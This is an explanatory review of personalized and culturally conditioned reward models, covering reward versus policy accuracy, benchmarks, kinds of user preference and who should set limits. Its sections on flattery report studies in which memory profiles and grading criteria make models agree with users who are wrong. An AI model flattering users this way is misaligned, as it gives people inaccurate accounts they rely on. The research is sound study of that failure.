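One score per response might not capture a country's preferences, even if they were measured perfectly. The argument for a single score is that a reward model only has to rank good advice above bad advice, not describe what a custom means. A person who understands the custom could rank the advice by giving each response a number.

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz used the term "thick description" for an account of what an act means to those involved. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) apply this idea to language models. They argue that to give a culturally aligned answer, a model must represent the relevant cultural setting, be able to express layers of meaning, and connect its answer to the context and intent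 in the user's prompt. On this view, a model can be culturally aligned only in particular conversations, not in general.

In Japan, mourners customarily bring cash to a funeral in a special envelope, and the family later sends a gift in return. The meaning of this condolence money depends on who gives it and why. Suppose a user asks whether to bring an envelope to the funeral of a business contact's father. If the user is a colleague, an ordinary sum expresses sympathy and helps with the costs. If the user is a supplier who hopes to win a contract, a large sum may look like an attempt to create a debt. If the family has asked for no money, bringing some anyway may burden them with sending a gift.

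Suppose the advice "Bring an envelope" is worth 1 in 80% of such cases and −3 in the other 20%. Its average value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2. Advising the user to ask a colleague what the family expects is worth 0.5 in every case. A reward model given only the fact that the user is in Japan will score asking a colleague higher. If it is also given the user's role, the purpose of the gift and the family's wishes, it can favor the envelope when it is appropriate and asking a colleague otherwise. The average value then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

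Richer context therefore supplies much of the missing meaning in this case, and a single score works once the model has that context. But some meanings depend on facts that the user doesn't know, such as an old quarrel between the families. People may also disagree about the meaning. A supplier may be sincerely grieving while the family suspects an ulterior motive, and a single score can only reflect one of these readings or a blend of them.

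An average score can also hide differences within a group. Occhipinti and colleagues give an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a comment about abortion laws was. Both groups had the same average, 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the men chose one of two neighboring ratings near the middle, while two women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. A model that predicted the correct average for each group would not show that the women disagreed more than the men.

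Written reasoning could include meanings that a number can't convey, for example that the family may feel indebted to the supplier, and it would let a person who knows the situation check the model's interpretation. However, reasoning can change a verdict without improving it. Khan and colleagues asked language models to choose between job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles. Requiring an explanation before the rating produced some of the largest shifts in their study, but they did not test whether the new ratings were closer to people's own.

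Orlowski and colleagues recommend observing real conversations and asking people from the relevant background what an answer means to them. Their paper is an argument and includes no such experiment, so it remains unclear to what extent written reasoning captures thick meaning.

### What culture-conditioned models can capture

Average quality ratings can overstate how well a model represents different cultures. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, compared the morals that people and language models drew from stories across 14 pairs of languages and cultures. The models' morals resembled people's, and human evaluators preferred the models' versions. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and drew on a narrower set of widely shared values.

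With suitable data, a reward model conditioned on country or culture can capture:

- average differences between populations on the questions that researchers asked
- norms that someone has written down, and local facts such as public holidays
- differences in style, such as length or formality, if the candidate responses varied in these ways
- the share of a population that holds each view, if the model represents a spread of judgments
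- a useful first guess about a new user, on topics where groups differ sharply

It cannot capture the following, or researchers have not yet shown that it can:

- which side a particular user takes when a country is divided
- the preferences of migrants and minorities whom the label describes badly
- preferences on topics that are very different from those in the data
- changes in a culture since researchers collected the data
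- what an act means when that depends on relationships or motives missing from the conversation

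## Whether responses follow the reward, and which differences they should follow

Most of the results so far measure how often a reward model correctly predicts people's choices. But users see the responses of a language model that the reward model helped to train or guide, and better predictions don't guarantee better responses. If responses do follow the reward, developers also have to decide which of a user's preferences the reward should include.

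### Better predictions, similar responses

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested the whole chain from choices to responses. They argue that fine-tuning a language model for each user would cost too much, so they kept one language model and let each user's reward model guide its writing. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and each candidate v gets the score

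log π(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far, v).

Here π is the language model's probability, r is the user's reward for the text including v, and w is the weight given to the reward. The candidate with the highest score comes next in the text.

Reward accuracy, the usual measure, is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. Policy accuracy is the same percentage for the combined score that guides the writing. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to measure the writing itself. It pairs research paper abstracts with the titles their authors wrote. In each comparison, the rejected title comes from a similar paper by someone else. The guided model writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how much its words overlap with those of the author's own title, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results for the smallest language model, which has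 0.5 billion parameters.

| | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 40.3 |
| Single reward | 85.0% | 66.4% | 41.4 |
| Single reward, averaged over all tokens | 84.7% | 79.1% | 31.4 |
| LoRe (personal weights on shared functions) | 65.6% | 67.8% | 41.4 |
| Small network for each user, averaged version | 67.3% | 60.1% | 41.4 |

Three reward models with accuracies from 66% to 85% produced titles of the same quality. The titles' ROUGE-1 scores are so close that the rewards probably changed few words. Titles guided by the reward model with the highest policy accuracy were much worse than titles generated without guidance.

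With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the three methods tied again, at about 46. Putting the user's most relevant past examples in the prompt, without any reward model, reached 48.9. Evaluating each reward model's results with that same model would have hidden this, since the single reward scored its guided titles above unguided ones 99.9% of the time.

Reward accuracy also predicted policy accuracy poorly on Reddit summaries and PRISM, where the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. LoRe was an exception on the summaries, with 83% reward accuracy and 81% policy accuracy, compared with 62% to 65% for the unguided language model. The accuracy of a personal reward can therefore carry over to the combined score, at least for a simple difference in style.

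These experiments used small models. No users judged the results, and an author might like a title that shares few words with their own. In PRISM-X, where participants judged the responses, personalization added little beyond training on everyone's ratings.

### Why accuracy and guidance come apart

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but training a language model on those scores also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose a language model is equally likely to write Ana a long, warm reply or a short, plain one. One reward model ranks every reply correctly, but it scores these two 0.51 and 0.50 and uses the rest of its range for replies that the language model almost never writes. A second reward model scores the two replies 1 and 0 but ranks many of the rare ones wrongly.

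In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the gradient toward the warm reply is p(1 − p) times the gap in scores, where p is the reply's current probability. This gives 0.0025 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second, so a policy learns Ana's preference much faster from the second, even though it is less accurate. More training would not fully close the difference. With β at 0.1, a policy trained on the first reward model would end up favoring the warm reply by only e^0.1, or about 1.1 to 1.

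*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It defines reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that the language model is likely to write. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer. A reward model can also separate one language model's likely responses well and another's badly, so accuracy alone cannot show how well a reward model will work for training.

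Guiding a response as the model writes it is also difficult, because a reward model trained on complete replies has little basis for scoring an opening that different replies share. A religious and a secular reply to the grieving user, for example, may both begin "I'm so sorry for your loss". Rezk and colleagues suggest that one badly scored token can also make the rest of a response go wrong, even if the scores are right on average.

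### A benchmark for personal requirements

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to build a test of reward models that does predict the quality of responses. It contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to cover those points and another to avoid them. On the user's points, human raters gave the covering responses about 4.9 out of 5 and the avoiding responses about 1.5. On factuality, relevance and helpfulness, the covering responses averaged 4.9 or more, and the avoiding responses between 4.3 and 4.7.

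The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%. But the main results leave out the user's history, so the reward models had no information about who was asking. Their success shows that many personal requirements are also things most people would want, and the small difference in general quality may have helped too. Adding the raw history lowered accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely requirements. This recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the results without history.

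To check the benchmark against actual responses, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also to train that model. A larger language model graded the answers against each user's points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the results are compatible with no relationship, although they call their benchmark a faithful predictor.

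### What deployed assistants use

Public descriptions of deployed assistants mostly concern instructions and memory. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) says that many assistants put a user profile or past conversations before the current message. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) says that Google's Gemini can use a person's web search history, and that the Meta AI app uses activity on Facebook and Instagram. *OpenAI’s message is simple* (Developments Today) reports that an OpenAI guide recommends personalizing ChatGPT with custom instructions, memory and reusable workflows called skills.

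None of these descriptions mentions a reward model that scores the same response differently for different users. Companies publish little about their training, so some may use one. The distinction is also not always clear, because an ordinary reward model can use a profile if the profile is part of the prompt during training.

### Five kinds of difference

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) says that personalization can concern a user's values, preferences about style, or knowledge about the user. Deciding what a reward model should follow requires finer distinctions, because a person's choices can reflect taste, need, moral conviction, factual belief or a wish to harm someone.

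Differences in taste are usually the easiest to accommodate. If Ben likes short answers, the reward model should give them higher scores. This is harder when he asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets and the shortest reply omits a warning about kidney damage. His taste is a good reason to keep the warning to one sentence, but not to leave it out.

A need can conflict with what a person chooses. A student might always pick complete solutions to math problems but need practice at solving them. Training on those choices would make the assistant worse at helping the student learn. The reward model should adapt to the need, but this requires information beyond the choices, such as what the student says when asked about their goal. If an adult just wants the answer, the assistant has much less reason to withhold it.

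A single standard can easily be unfair when people's moral convictions differ. Suppose a devout parent asks how to talk to a teenage son who has left the family's religion. A reply that treats the religion as the problem would be of little use to the parent, so the reward model should favor advice that takes the parent's faith seriously. But the son's interests also matter, so if the parent would prefer a reply that recommends throwing him out of the house, that preference should not raise the reply's score.

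A user's factual beliefs are a reason for a reward model to favor a different explanation, but not different facts. If a user who believes on religious grounds that the Earth is 6,000 years old asks about the age of a fossil, a good reply could acknowledge the belief respectfully and explain how geologists date rocks, but it shouldn't endorse the wrong age. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give claims based on faith or values a separate label, because evidence often can't settle them. That label covers claims about whether God exists, but not claims about a fossil's age, even when someone disputes the age for religious reasons.

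Finally, the grieving user might want to write to a sister who missed the funeral, and might prefer whichever draft would hurt her most. The letter would be legal and the anger is understandable, so the reward model could reasonably favor a blunt draft over a polite one, but it should not score a draft higher because it would cause the sister more pain. If the user instead wanted to find a former partner who had moved away to escape them, the reward model shouldn't adapt to that wish at all.

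Pairwise choices don't label these differences, so a user vector can mix them together. The model with personal weights on shared features partly solves this if the features have clear meanings. Developers could let the weights on length, tone and religious content vary between people but keep the weights on accuracy and harm to others the same for everyone.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, show why such protection may be necessary. They fine-tuned a reward model on individual users' choices and found that its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. The drop was large with two synthetic datasets but small with real choices between Reddit summaries, where people disagreed less. In one of the synthetic datasets, users' preferences differed only on expertise, informativeness and style. These users had not asked for unsafe answers, so the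 drop in safety was a side effect of learning their other preferences.

### The case for adapting widely

A single standard also follows somebody's preferences. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) object to a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which feedback from typically fewer than 100 people, working under developers' guidelines, shapes a system for hundreds of millions. On this view, refusing to personalize leaves most users with an assistant shaped by other people's choices. Kirk and colleagues mention an earlier system that answered "what does a wedding look like?" mainly with Western customs.

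Respect for persons supports adaptation because people have a claim to live by their own convictions, and an assistant that keeps steering them toward its developer's convictions makes this harder. Adaptation can also help people who communicate in ways that the usual training data cover poorly, such as speakers of minority dialects and some people with disabilities.

People with minority preferences can lose the most when a single reward is used for everyone. In one of Dong and colleagues' synthetic datasets, the majority's choice matched one user's preference only 33% of the time. A single reward failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate reward model for each user preserved them. A method that shared information between users had the best average accuracy but only partly protected this user, so a good average can hide poor results for the users personalization is supposed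 to help.

These arguments are strongest for differences in taste, need and moral conviction. They give less support to endorsing false beliefs, because respecting someone's right to hold a belief doesn't require telling them it is true.

### Flattery and other reasons for limits

Sycophancy means agreeing with users when they need correction. Jain and colleagues tested whether personal context increases it, using two weeks of real conversations from 38 US college students. Adding a memory profile made personal advice more agreeable by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the user's past conversations in the prompt, and 15% more agreeable with synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. Some of the effect therefore comes from having a conversation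 in the prompt rather than from information about the user.

Agreement is sometimes right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement with claims that a model should have challenged or qualified. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written to elicit such agreement. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of such agreement for every model, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 6.97. A profile of a different person made little difference. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

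The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often flattery occurs in ordinary use. Both studies also put personal information in the prompt, which is similar to what deployed systems do but doesn't test a user-conditioned reward.

People favor flattery less consistently than is often assumed. In three preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable response more often, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. A personal reward model could still learn to reward flattery from users who particularly like it, even if the average user doesn't.

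Written principles can introduce flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that they thought likely to encourage flattery and asked a language model to write grading criteria for each. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model with each set of criteria and found about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than with criteria for the opposite value. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes another form of flattery, where an assistant confirms a memory of the user that it never stored.

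A system with little information about a person has to rely on guesses from similar users or group labels, which risks stereotyping. A more accurate picture requires more personal data, which reduces privacy. Kirk and colleagues warn that profiling is more likely when a system infers traits without asking. Asking makes more work for users, especially those the default serves badly.

Personalization might also divide society by giving people with different politics different accounts of the same events. Kirk and colleagues base this concern mainly on research about social media. Jain and colleagues provide some direct evidence that models can tailor accounts in this way. When a model had correctly inferred participants' views, its political explanations reflected those views more closely, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. They did not test whether this made anyone's views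 more extreme.

Harm to third parties is a different kind of objection, because the person harmed did not choose the response. Even a perfect record of the user's preferences would not show how the sister would feel on reading the letter, so the reward model needs another source of information about her interests.

### Who sets the limits?

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control over model outputs, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one. Laws prohibit some outputs for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets further limits, for example on whether a model may adopt far-right or far-left values. Users then control what remains, such as style and reading level.

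Kirk and colleagues note that political philosophers would defend different limits on personalization. John Stuart Mill's harm principle might allow any personalization that harms nobody else, while a view that puts more weight on community might reject personalization that damages the common good even if it harms no particular person.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, sets a similar order of authority. Instructions from OpenAI come first, then those of developers who build on its models, then those of users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines within boundaries that OpenAI sets. The document also sets defaults for style and personality (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*).

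This arrangement lets a company respond quickly to problems and makes the rules public, but it leaves the most disputed decisions to an organization with a commercial interest in them. A company may profit from an assistant that people enjoy using, including one that flatters them. Governments have their own interests, and a law against harmful speech can also suppress dissent.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a way for more people to take part in such decisions. An AI agent interviews a person, then represents them in a discussion with other agents, while another AI drafts the shared policy. The researchers first simulated people and asked the agents to write rules in ordinary language, but the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers therefore switched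 to dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities, where more money for one means less for another. Rules about personalization may need similarly concrete choices, since nearly everyone can agree to "respect diverse values".

In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each tried three processes. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between direct participation and representation by an agent. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct participation, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point ratings, agents closed only about half of the gap.

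Each person discussed the budget with AI agents playing other people, so the experiment doesn't show whether real groups would accept a result that their agents negotiated. People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part directly (15.4 percentage points) than when an agent spoke for them (13.9). Someone who sends an agent may miss arguments that would have changed their mind.

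The agents had unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people rather than the 746 participants, Anthis and colleagues measured how closely the final budget matched each simulated person's preferred one. If someone wanted to split the money 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four priorities, and the group gave each 25%, the two budgets would overlap by 80%.

People had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferred numbers. Exaggerating the numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. A person could therefore gain influence over shared rules by giving shrewder instructions or using a better model, without a better argument or more supporters. Of the human participants, 80% were moderately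 or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same limited number of turns to speak, but have not tested whether this would make influence more equal.
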